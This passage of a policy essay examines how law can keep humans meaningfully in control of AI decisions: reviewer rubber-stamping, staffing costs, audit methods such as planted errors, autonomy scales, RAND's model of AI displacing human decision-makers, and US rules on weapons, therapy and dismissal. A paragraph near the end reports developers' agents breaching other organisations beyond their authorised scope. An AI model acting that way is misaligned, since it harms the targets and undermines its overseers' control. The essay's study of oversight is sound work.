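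Green also thinks that oversight rules do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable and by letting agencies and vendors blame the front-line official when something goes wrong. Article 27 requires only a description of the human oversight, but Green wants an agency to justify in writing both its use of an algorithm and its oversight plan, with evidence that the plan works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

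Most of Green's evidence comes from risk scores and older software, so it might not carry over to reviewers of modern AI. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) report a randomised experiment on a more recent kind of work, with 2,784 people recruited online in the United States. Each person checked ten suggested figures for carbon dioxide emissions against tables in company reports. The researchers varied whether the first three suggestions were right, whether people had to correct the errors they flagged, and whether accuracy earned a bonus.

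People who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. The loan officer who has to write an explanation faces the same problem, which suggests an easy improvement: make agreeing take as much effort as disagreeing. The bonus had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was attitude to AI, which the researchers had measured a week earlier in what looked like a separate survey. Sceptics caught more errors, and people who favoured automation relied on it too much. An employer that wanted few AI suggestions rejected could therefore hire people who favour automation and still comply with Article 26.

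The experiment is a limited guide to professional oversight. Beck and colleagues wrote the suggestions themselves instead of taking them from a live model, so they learned how people treat advice they think comes from AI. Also, the participants were online workers with no career at stake. However, the task was easier to check than most critical decisions, because the correct figure was in the table.

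A hiring experiment found much stronger deference. According to *BiasLab* (2026), which tests language models for bias on workplace questions, people without AI help chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. When they received recommendations from an AI that favoured one race, they chose the favoured candidates up to 90 per cent of the time. That maximum may not be typical, but the reviewers passed on a bias from the model that they had not shown when working alone.

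Human oversight can be hard to sustain partly because AI systems are good enough to trust. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people who judged answers with help from an AI system they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It concludes that giving such people meaningful help is far from simple. If a model is wrong in one case out of 100, a reviewer will usually be right to agree with it, and each time they agree without incident, careful checking seems less worthwhile.

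But these studies mostly measure accuracy, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are worried about influence. A judge who detains people against a tool's advice may be making bad decisions, but she is not rubber-stamping. If the purpose of oversight is to keep people in charge, her independence counts in its favour, even though defendants are harmed by any bad decisions. Because an agency that promises both accuracy and human control may deliver neither, a legislature has to decide how much accuracy it will give up for control, and it should state that choice openly.

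### How many reviewers the work requires

Time is the easiest of the five conditions to put a price on. Consider a lender that makes 12,000 decisions a day, all of which legally need a human reviewer. If each takes 8 minutes and a reviewer has 7 working hours a day,

12,000 × 8 minutes = 1,600 hours, and 1,600 ÷ 7 ≈ 229 reviewers.

At 20 seconds each,

12,000 × 20 seconds ≈ 67 hours, and 67 ÷ 7 ≈ 10 reviewers.

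If a reviewer costs $40 an hour, a careful review costs about $5.33 per decision and a glance costs 22 cents. Over 250 working days, the lender saves about $15 million by having its staff glance at decisions instead of reviewing them carefully, and a human still signs every decision.

These numbers help to test one of the stronger claims in *Gradual Disempowerment*, that close oversight of AI labour may not work because the labour will be "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee". Speed, size and complexity cause different problems, and a law can address some of them better than others.

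Employing 229 reviewers would be manageable for the lender, which would have needed a comparable staff to make the decisions before it had a model, but it would take away much of the saving from automation. The number of reviewers needed also rises in proportion to the number of decisions. A lender with ten times as many decisions would need about 2,290 reviewers, while running the model ten times as often might cost very little. If a country employed a million full-time reviewers at 8 minutes a case, they could handle about 52 million decisions a day. That would be plenty for loans, transplants and deportations, but not for an economy in which AI agents made billions of small purchases and adjustments.

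Even with unlimited reviewers, each case would wait at least 8 minutes. That delay doesn't matter for a mortgage, but it rules out individual review of card payments or power grid decisions. People can approve the policies for those in advance, but not the individual acts.

Complex recommendations take longer than 8 minutes to check. If the model bases each one on analysis that takes a specialist two hours to check, the same 12,000 decisions need about 3,430 reviewers. Beyond some level of complexity, no reviewer can follow the reasoning, even with more time. Kulveit and colleagues suggest elsewhere in their paper that the law could require AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable to people. For critical decisions, such a requirement could matter more than the number of reviewers, because under it a bank could not use a recommendation that its officers were unable to check.

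The claim is therefore convincing for AI labour as a whole but too strong for a short list of critical decisions that can wait. For those decisions, the main obstacle to strict oversight is cost, and $5.11 per decision is a good measure of the temptation to give it up.

The lender could need fewer reviewers if people judged only part of each case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) tested this approach on reviews of conference papers. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was off by about 1.87 points on average when it scored papers from 1 to 10 by itself. Statistical adjustment cut the error to about 0.70, while full human review had an error below 0.50. When people judged just three aspects of each paper, selected by the method, the combined error was 0.475, slightly better than full human review. If lending worked the same way and the selected questions took 3 minutes, the lender would need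 86 reviewers instead of 229.

That would be a real saving, and it might well produce accurate decisions. But software would choose the questions people answered, and they would see the rest of the file only if they looked for it. The number of reviewers also matters because a lender depends more on 229 skilled people than on ten who press a button.

### RAND's three routes to lost agency

Moon and Boudreaux's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026) provides a way to describe what a signature leaves unprotected. The report, written for the American research organisation RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. Its basic concept is a decisive coalition, a set of members who can settle the outcome if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

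For example, a bank's credit committee might have five members and decide by majority vote. Any three members can settle a question, so there are ten minimal coalitions, each with three members. Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways in which AI could reduce human agency in such a group.

1. People can be automated out of decisions. If the bank removes four members and leaves one person with a model's advice, the size of the minimal coalition falls from three to one. If it removes that person as well, no human is left.

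2. AI systems can join the deciding group. If the bank gives two of the five votes to AI systems, only one of the ten possible majorities of three consists entirely of humans. If it gives them a third vote, the AI systems can outvote the humans, who can no longer win without at least one of them.

3. AI can choose the options that people see. All five members may still be human, with the same votes as before, but a model picks which four of 60 proposals reach the meeting. The coalitions haven't changed at all, and the members can't miss proposals they have never heard of.

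A rule that a human must sign each decision only prevents the bank from removing the last person. The bank could still give a model a vote, or require the model's approval before an officer may depart from its advice. The rule also doesn't affect which proposals the model leaves out.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human presence in decisive coalitions for democratic governance, military uses and critical infrastructure. These minimums would be stronger than a signature rule because they would also limit AI votes. But counting members isn't enough. Three human members who always vote as a model recommends would meet a threshold of three, but the model would in effect decide every vote. Boudreaux seems aware of this problem. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the research, he suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations,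 how much time they have, and how many tasks each system handles. He also describes plans for "agency audits" that would assess how each new model might affect human decision-making.

Controlling which options reviewers see would need a different rule. The law could make the deployer record the options its system excluded and show reviewers a random sample of them. If a hiring model cuts 1,000 applicants to 20, the manager might also receive five of the other 980, mixed in with the finalists and unmarked. If she often preferred them to the model's choices, the bank and the inspector would learn that the model was screening out people she wanted. The rule would cost little money to follow, but it would work less well for decisions such as investment, where the excluded options may be endless.

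In the model's end state, one minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. If that coalition consisted of AI systems, people would need its consent to regain control. Boudreaux adds that by then people might have lost the necessary skills, and that removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complicated. Moon and Boudreaux therefore want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping people who know how to do the work.

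### What an inspector could check

The record of decisions is the easiest evidence to collect. Article 26 requires deployers to keep their high-risk systems' automatically generated logs for at least six months. To make oversight auditable, the logs should also record what the reviewer saw, which documents she opened, when she started and finished, and whether she agreed. Six months is short, since an inspector who came once a year would find half the record gone, and the woman in the SCHUFA case waited five years for her ruling. A deployer can also falsify logs, or configure its software to open every document whether or not anyone reads it. Sending copies to the regulator each day would make later changes easier to detect, but it wouldn't show that anyone had read the documents.

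Time per case is harder to fake than it looks, because an inspector can estimate it from the payroll. If the lender makes 12,000 decisions a day and employs ten reviewers for 7 hours each, they can't have spent more than 21 seconds on the average case, even if the logs show more. This is the easiest check available, and it would expose the worst rubber-stamping. Reviewers need time to pay attention, but spending the time doesn't prove that they did. Once the regulator sets a minimum of 8 minutes, reviewers can leave a file open while they answer email, and the lender can count people who do other work as reviewers.

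A low override rate doesn't show whether oversight is working, because an officer who never overrules a model may be careless or may have an excellent model. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) shows how hard it can be to tell which. Two experts reviewed a language model's decisions about information from clinical-trial protocols. They confirmed all 24 decisions in a random sample and 35 of the 40 lowest-confidence decisions. The disagreements in the second group suggest that the experts were paying attention. But 24 agreements in a row can't establish that the model is nearly perfect, since a model that was wrong 10 per cent of the time would produce that result in about 8 per cent of such samples.

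An employer can also inflate its override rate. If the regulator expects 5 per cent, managers can tell staff to reverse a few unimportant recommendations each day. A fall in the rate is harder to explain away. If a lender's override rate drops from 6 per cent to 1 per cent over a year in which neither the model nor the applicants have changed much, its reviewers have probably stopped checking the recommendations.

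#### Planted errors

An inspector can learn more by planting recommendations that are known to be wrong. At 12,000 decisions a day, the lender makes about 240,000 in a month of 20 working days. The regulator could plant 50 errors among them at random and require the reviewers to catch at least 40. If they catch a share *p* of all such errors, the chance that they pass is

P(pass) = the sum, for *k* from 40 to 50, of C(50, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(50 − *k*),

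where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* errors out of 50. The same calculation for a test with ten errors and a pass mark of eight shows why the number matters.

| Share of errors that reviewers really catch | Chance of catching at least 40 of 50 | Chance of catching at least 8 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 93% |
| 80% | 58% | 68% |
| 70% | 8% | 38% |
| 60% | 0.2% | 17% |

An office that misses 40% of errors almost never passes a test with 50 errors, but it passes a test with ten errors about once in six attempts. The larger test would still take the lender less than 7 hours, at 8 minutes for each of the 50 cases.

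The test also needs correct recommendations, or an office could pass by rejecting everything. The regulator could include 50 of them and fail the office if reviewers overruled more than ten. Beck and colleagues distinguish between accepting wrong recommendations (undercorrection) and rejecting correct ones (overcorrection), and a reviewer can be good at avoiding one mistake and bad at avoiding the other.

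Planted cases must not hurt anyone, so the regulator would have to use invented applicants or altered versions of closed files. This creates the main opportunity for cheating, because someone at the lender has to help insert the files and keep them from taking effect, and that person can warn the reviewers. Staff may also learn to recognise test files by their odd addresses or missing history. The regulator could reduce this risk by varying the source of the files and testing at irregular times.

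Which errors the regulator plants matters even more. Any reviewer will notice a salary with an extra zero, but few may notice that a model has treated a seasonal worker as unemployed. A regulator that planted only obvious errors would certify an office that missed all the difficult ones, so it would do better to plant mistakes the model has made in real cases.

#### Deciding a sample again

A regulator can find those mistakes by having some of the cases decided again by other people, who must not see the model's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research that found errors tend to be more systematic when people correct machine suggestions than when they work alone. Reviewers who have seen the same suggestion may therefore agree with each other and all be wrong.

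For instance, the regulator might draw 400 of the month's 240,000 cases and find that the lender's reviewers overruled the model in 8, or 2 per cent. Independent officers who work from the files alone disagree with the model in 60, or 15 per cent. Some of this gap could be ordinary disagreement, since two careful people may differ over a borderline applicant. To measure it, the regulator has a second group of officers decide the same cases. If the two groups differ in only 20 cases, ordinary disagreement can't explain most of the 60, and the lender's reviewers have very likely been accepting decisions they would not have made themselves.

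This comparison estimates how often people would have disagreed with the model if it hadn't influenced them, which the override rate doesn't measure. It also suits decisions without a single right answer, because it measures independence as well as accuracy. Deciding 400 cases twice takes about 107 hours, which is a lot for one inspection but far less than the 1,600 hours that full review requires every day.

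The regulator could use those hours more efficiently. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes a method for evaluating AI systems in which a language model rates every item and people rate a sample, with more sampling of the kinds of item where the model predicts people's ratings poorly. An inspector could likewise look more closely at unusual applicants. However, a deployer that knew which kinds of case the inspector neglected could limit its careless reviewing to those, so part of the sample should be drawn at random from all cases.

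A deployer could cheat by choosing the sample or the independent officers itself. Officers who have worked with the model for years may also judge as it does even when they can't see its output, and eventually there may be few people left who learned the work without it. Regular re-decision would give some people a reason to keep practising, and it would provide the test of reversibility that Moon and Boudreaux recommend.

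### Whether reviewers may use AI help

A reviewer with 229 colleagues and many files to read will want an AI assistant to summarise them, and a complete ban would lose real benefits. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) examined language models used to choose studies for research reviews and found that they flagged some studies that people had wrongly rejected and the reviews might otherwise have missed. The paper recommends using a model as an outside opinion on decisions people have already made, especially for novices and small teams.

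It matters whether the reviewer forms a judgment before or after seeing the AI's. Boudreaux told RAND that he writes down his own ideas before he consults a model, because he worries that he'll tend to accept whatever it gives him. A rule could likewise require the loan officer to read the file and record a provisional decision before she sees the assistant's objections, with both her first and final decisions kept in the log. This procedure prevents the assistant from framing the case for her, but it saves little time because she has to read the file herself. If she starts from an AI summary instead, the assistant has chosen which facts she sees, which is a milder form of the problem RAND describes, where AI chooses the options.

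An assistant built on the same model that produced the recommendation is the worst choice, because it may repeat the model's mistake and make it look independently confirmed. A model from another developer is safer, though two models trained on similar data can still share errors. The regulator could test the assistant by giving it the planted errors and seeing which ones it misses.

A regulator could also directly measure how AI help affects reviewers' decisions. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes a suitable trial at the ICML conference, which randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to a conservative policy on using language models and 912 to a permissive one. The trial compared the two groups' reviews of 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group. A large bank could run the same kind of trial, with some officers using an assistant and others reviewing the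 same files without one.

A ban on consulting AI models would be hard to enforce. The ICML researchers ran some of the reviews through software that detects AI-written text, but a loan officer may record only a yes or a no, which leaves no text to check. She could also photograph the screen and consult a model on her own phone. Planted errors and repeat decisions would still show whether she was catching mistakes, so the law would do better to require tests of her results than to police every tool she uses.

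## Limits on AI autonomy in particular domains

An autonomy limit restricts what an AI system may do, whereas human review takes place after the system has proposed a decision. Kulveit and colleagues do not specify which domains should have such limits. American legislators and officials have already chosen several, from nuclear weapons to psychotherapy, and their rules vary widely in how easily they could be enforced.

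### What a limit can restrict

Suppose a property company puts an AI agent in charge of 2,000 rented flats. The agent answers tenants, books and pays plumbers, and files for eviction when rent is late. Lawmakers could limit the agent in four ways.

A limit on AI autonomy could restrict the type of action, for instance by forbidding AI agents to file for eviction. Courts keep a record of every filing, so a breach would be easy to find. But an agent could still choose which late-paying tenants to report to the property manager, and if she files against everyone it reports, the agent is in effect deciding whom to file against.

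They could restrict how long an agent works without supervision, because mistakes accumulate. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mistake in 50 steps is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39 per cent.

If someone checks an agent's work after every ten steps, the chance of a mistake in each stretch is about 10 per cent, and the checker can correct it before the agent builds on it. Hours are a poor unit for limiting unchecked work, since an agent may do a day's human work in minutes. The limit would also have to apply to the whole job, because a company could otherwise divide the job among five agents that each stay within the limit.

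A third option is to restrict the agent's resources, such as money, accounts, data and computing power. A $2,000 cap on repairs limits the damage even from mistakes that nobody foresaw, and a bank can enforce it by declining the payment. The weakness is that some very serious acts are cheap, such as filing for eviction, which may cost less than fixing a boiler.

Finally, lawmakers could specify when a person must approve the agent's work. Approving the plan takes the least time, but the agent may run into something the plan didn't cover. Approving the finished work is fine for a draft letter, but it comes too late if a tenant has already lost her home.

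A sensible law would probably combine these restrictions. It could let the agent arrange repairs costing up to $2,000 by itself, require a weekly check of that work, and require a manager to approve each eviction before the agent files it.

### Five levels of autonomy

A regulator could try to set a maximum level of autonomy instead of listing restrictions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels based on the role left to the user. The right-hand column applies them to a tenant's broken boiler.

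| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The manager directs the repair, and the agent does only what she tells it to |
| 2 | Collaborator | They plan and divide the work together, and she can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads the repair and asks for her preferences, such as whether to replace the boiler |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks her only when it gets stuck or when a step is risky, such as a bill above $2,000 |
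| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and she can only monitor it |

Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat autonomy as a design choice separate from ability. A very capable model can work at level 1 if its developer makes it wait for instructions. They suggest that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates" setting the highest level at which an agent may operate in a particular environment.

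SAE International, an engineering association, publishes a scale of driving automation from level 0 to level 5. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites it as evidence that such a scale can be a basis for regulation. The framework helps companies sort their own agents by risk. It uses the five user roles and requires stricter controls at higher levels.

A company can also use its system's level on the driving scale to avoid a rule. In 2020 Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that the city-driving feature of its "Full Self-Driving" software was a level 2 system, which requires a human driver's constant attention. California's permit rules for autonomous vehicles begin at level 3, so they didn't apply to the feature.

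Levels of autonomy are less settled for AI agents than for cars. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), researchers measure autonomy by how well the agent performs tasks, by the agent's role or by the user's role. The word "consultant" has nearly opposite meanings on two of these scales. On the scale based on the agent's role, the AI is a consultant at level 2 and acts only when a person calls on it. On Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale, which is based on the user's role, the user is a consultant at level 3 and the agent takes the initiative. A statute that referred to level 2 or level 3 without naming the scale would invite litigation.

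Even a single scale can place the same machine at two levels. A passenger in a Waymo driverless taxi only observes, which is level 5. But the car can request advice from Waymo's remote staff in ambiguous situations, which looks more like level 3. A regulator would have to specify whose role determines the level.

The boundary between levels 4 and 5 is the hardest to enforce. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless approvals" among the open problems of level 4, along with how an agent should recognise a consequential action that its user didn't specify in advance. A manager who approves all 60 of the agent's requests each day without reading them is effectively an observer, even though her formal role is approver. An inspector could detect this by planting errors in the requests, but that requires testing people at work, which can't be done by certifying the software.

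A regulator could therefore use the levels in a permit that covers a named task and gives its own definition of each role. They are much less suitable as the basis for a general offence, such as operating an agent above level 3, because a company could dispute the level of almost any agent.

### Rules that already reserve acts for people

The American rules below each limit machine autonomy in one domain. The table compares them on the five points that any such rule must settle.

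| Rule | Whom it binds | Act and threshold | Proof | Enforcer and sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear policy in the 2025 defence authorisation act | The federal government | Using nuclear weapons must require "positive human actions" | None specified | None named |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | The Defense Department | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Senior officials' approval before development and before use | The department itself; no fixed penalty |
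| Illinois's 2025 therapy act | Therapists and anyone who offers therapy | AI may not make independent treatment decisions or conduct therapy with clients | A licensed professional's approval of AI-generated plans | The state licensing department; up to $10,000 per violation |
| California's medical necessity rule | Health plans and insurers | Only a qualified clinician may deny, delay or modify care as medically unnecessary | The clinician's review of the individual case; state inspection of the software | Two state regulators; administrative penalties, and wilful violation by a health plan is a crime |
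| California's SB 947 | Public and private employers | No discipline or dismissal based solely on an automated system | A human's corroboration if the employer relied primarily on the system | The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors; $500 per violation |

### Human control of weapons

The nuclear policy covers the most serious act in the table but has the weakest enforcement. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, is a statement of policy that the use of AI should not compromise the functioning of nuclear weapons, the verification of orders, or the principle that a human must act to carry out a president's decision to use the weapons. It doesn't mention inspectors, tests or penalties. If a future administration automated one step of a launch, people outside the government probably wouldn't find out.

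The policy also leaves a gap, because it protects the orders that follow the president's decision but not the information that leads to it. A president with a few minutes to respond to a warning depends on what the warning system reports. If an AI system produced that report, people could take every required action and the AI might still have determined the outcome. The same section of the act supports using AI in early-warning networks, with a general call for care.

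Directive 3000.09 uses a much vaguer standard. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, covers the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

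This does not require a human to approve each strike, though people often think it does. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person may judge the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that can then operate autonomously. The human judgement could come hours before the weapon picks a target.

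Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before development, and three must approve it again before its use in operations. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for an "urgent military need". Congress has gradually demanded more information about these decisions. It now requires annual reports on approvals and deployments until the end of 2029. It also requires written notice within 30 days of each waiver, stating the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress might not learn if the Pentagon extended a waiver beyond that duration.

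The directive's wording may change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The House's draft of the next defence act would require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. The Senate's draft is more detailed but keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that nobody can agree even on what "autonomous weapons" means.

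Meanwhile, the Pentagon is buying more autonomous weapons. On 30 September, Secretary Pete Hegseth launched Project Agincourt to prepare a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The officials who decide what level of human judgement is appropriate work for the department that is buying the weapons.

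### Therapy, insurance and dismissal

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (2025) sets much more concrete limits. It lets therapists use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing, and adopt AI-drafted treatment plans if they review and approve them. Therapists may not let AI make treatment decisions independently, conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions. Companies may not offer therapy in the state unless a licensed professional conducts it.

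The department that enforces the Illinois act also licenses therapists, so it knows who they are, and therapists who break the law risk their careers. Chatbot companies are harder to police because the act exempts self-help materials and a company can describe its product as "wellness" support. After the act passed, some AI therapy companies blocked users in Illinois, while others waited for more legal clarity. General-purpose chatbots are also hard to police, since people can tell them about their depression even if no one advertises them as therapists.

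Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, whose medical necessity rule took effect in January 2025, software may approve treatment by itself, but only a licensed clinician competent in the relevant field may refuse it on grounds of medical necessity. This sensibly concentrates human work on the decisions that can hurt patients. If an insurer handles 12,000 requests a day and software approves 92 per cent of them, clinicians need to review only 960. At 8 minutes each, that takes 18 clinicians, compared with 229 to review every request.

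California's rule doesn't guarantee that the clinician will think about the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment claims in two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its system. California's rule is better than a bare signature requirement because the clinician must consider the patient's own history and circumstances, but the state still has to check that clinicians do so.

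California recently extended the same idea to medical treatment. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that another law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law on dismissal, SB 947 (the No Robo Bosses Act), on 30 September 2026. It doesn't apply until 1 July 2027, so there is no enforcement to assess. A year earlier he had vetoed a broader bill, objecting that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). The vetoed bill would have covered hiring, promotions and job assignments, and would have protected independent contractors as well as employees (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions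 For the Workplace*).

Under the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on the system must direct a human to corroborate the decision, and may not use the output if that person can't corroborate it or finds it misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing what it has done.

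A reviewer may meet the corroboration requirement by using the same data that produced the system's output. Suppose software recommends dismissing a courier because of late deliveries, but the deliveries were late because the company gave him the longest routes. A manager who checks the delivery times will find them accurate and can corroborate the decision without learning that his routes caused the delays. The act protects employees from retaliation for asserting their own rights, but it doesn't clearly protect a manager whose bosses think she rejects too many recommendations.

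The $500 penalty is small. If proper corroboration takes two hours of a manager's time at $40 an hour, it costs $80, so an employer would save money by skipping it whenever the chance of getting caught was below 16 per cent. The employer's risk is higher than this suggests because enforcers can also seek punitive damages and legal fees in court. An early draft would also have let workers sue for damages themselves. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that legislators removed this provision before they passed the bill.

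The act puts the burden of proof on the employer, which must show that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This is valuable because the employer has the records. But the clause applies to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the act's main provisions refer to discipline and termination. Deactivation usually means cutting a driver or courier off from an app, and legislators dropped the word elsewhere in the bill. An employer could therefore argue that the burden doesn't shift when it dismisses someone.

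### Why acts are easier to police than degrees

The Illinois and California health rules restrict things that a licensed person or company either does or doesn't do. A patient knows when she has been refused, and the regulator can ask for the name and licence of the clinician responsible without having to measure how autonomous the insurer's software is. Under Directive 3000.09, by contrast, an investigator could have a complete record of a strike and still not know whether the level of human judgement was "appropriate".

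SB 947 contains both kinds of test. It is usually clear whether a company dismissed someone, but whether it relied "primarily" on software is a question of degree, and the act doesn't define the word. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* predicts litigation over it. An employer might claim that the software's score was only one factor among several, much as SCHUFA claimed its credit scores were only advice. Legislators could have avoided the dispute by requiring corroboration of every dismissal in which a manager saw a score. This would cost more, but an inspector could check compliance from the records.

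A limit on AI needs an enforcer outside the organisation, even when the act it covers is clearly defined. The US Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to rely solely on AI for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or refusals of government benefits, all of which are identifiable acts. But MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the department now lets its own chief AI officer waive any of the policy's requirements, including its prohibitions. The officer must document the reasons and can't waive requirements set by law or government-wide policy. The nuclear policy has the same weakness to a greater degree. Its subject is very clear, but it has no enforcer at all.

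Licensing helps with this because it gives the regulator a register of people to watch and a sanction that they fear. A therapist who loses her licence loses her livelihood, whereas a $500 penalty is trivial for a large employer. However, the evidence for the pattern comes mostly from how legislators drafted the rules, not from successful prosecutions. Illinois may find that unlicensed chatbots are too numerous for its clear rule to achieve much.

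### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell and colleagues oppose building fully autonomous agents at all, rather than limiting their use in each domain. They argue that the risks to people increase as people give up more control to a system. The paper ranks systems by how much the model determines what the program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on the program's next step. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and whether to continue. At the highest level, it can write and run new code without human control.

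They consider how autonomy affects a range of values, including safety, privacy, security and accuracy. An agent that can read someone's email and calendar can save her a lot of time, but it can also expose more of her private life. An error in a chatbot's answer may mislead her, while the same error in an agent may lead it to send money or delete files before she notices. They accept that less autonomous agents have benefits, but object to the last step in autonomy, at which no human can constrain what the system does.

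The 2025 gradual-disempowerment research uses a 1980 nuclear false alarm to show the value of human checks. American computers malfunctioned and indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews prepared for war, and people discovered the mistake by comparing the alert with other warning systems. A fully automatic response could have started a nuclear war.

The obvious objection to requiring human control is that people also make mistakes, and that keeping them in control can lead to deaths. Driverless cars provide some of the best data. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2025) compared crashes over 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. If the figures are right,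 a law requiring a human driver in every car would prevent this reduction in crashes.

The researchers worked for the company whose cars they studied, and the result applies to the cities and conditions in which those cars drove. The study also covers too few miles to show much about deaths. At the recent American rate of about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 0.7 deaths over the distance studied, so zero deaths would prove very little. Software can also repeat one mistake across a whole fleet. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas.

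A human supervisor in the car doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. The case fits Green's warning that oversight rules can shift blame to front-line operators.

But the driving data don't refute Mitchell and colleagues. Although a driverless taxi's passenger is only an observer on Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale, the taxi can't rewrite its program or decide to do something other than drive, so it falls well short of what Mitchell and colleagues want to prohibit. The data are evidence against requiring a human for every task that a machine can do safely, but they don't support giving an agent open-ended control over its tools and goals. Distinguishing these two kinds of autonomy resolves much of the disagreement.

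California's treatment of driverless cars offers a compromise. Companies need one permit to test with a safety driver, another to test without one, and a third to offer the cars to the public. The state can withdraw permission, as it did from Cruise in October 2023 after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. Regulators could use the same approach for agents that do a defined job, requiring evidence from each stage before allowing the next. This would be much harder for general-purpose agents, because nobody can test them on every job users might give them.

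A permit also works only if the agent stays within it. In 2026, developers' own agents acted outside their authorised scope. OpenAI found that its agents had likely attacked another company (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026), and Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during tests. The law can punish a developer afterwards, but it doesn't itself stop an agent, so a legal limit also needs technical containment that denies the agent the access it would need to exceed the limit.

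### Influence or error

Most of these rules exist to prevent errors, such as wrongly refusing someone surgery or attacking the wrong target. They protect human influence only as a side effect, and sometimes not at all.

Two of California's new employment laws regulate automation without stopping employers from replacing workers with software. From July 2027, an employer won't be able to let software alone dismiss a warehouse worker for poor performance, but it will still be able to dismiss her because software can do her job. The other law, SB 951, applies from January 2027 to the notices that employers must already give before mass layoffs. If automation is wholly or substantially the cause, the notice must list the affected jobs and the functions being automated, under the words "This notice is for a technology displacement". This will help the public measure how many jobs are lost to automation,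 but it gives the worker no power to prevent the loss of hers. For Kulveit and colleagues' purposes, her replacement matters far more than whether a human approved her dismissal.

Illinois comes closer to preserving dependence on people. The state reserves therapy for licensed people, so clinics still need therapists, who can refuse to do things they consider wrong. But some people who can't find or afford a therapist might have benefited from a cheap AI one. The rule also gives influence to therapists, whose interests may differ from those of their patients or the public. If patients move to general-purpose chatbots, the profession will lose that influence even if every clinic complies.

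In the military, the number of people involved matters at least as much as whether anyone is involved. The nuclear policy requires human actions to carry out a president's order, but doesn't specify how many people must take them. A launch that needs several officers is much better protected than one that needs a single aide, because each officer has a chance to refuse. The House's proposal to identify responsible commanders would make it easier to punish someone after an unlawful strike, but it would not prevent the centralised control over AI armies that Drago and Laine expect.

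Lawmakers could limit how many armed drones one operator may control. With a maximum of ten, a force of 10,000 drones would need 1,000 operators who were willing to use them. Inspectors could count operators and drones much more easily than they could assess whether someone had exercised an appropriate level of judgement. The limit would make the force slower and more expensive. A government that planned to use the drones against its own citizens would also have a strong reason to repeal the limit first, although the repeal would give a visible warning.

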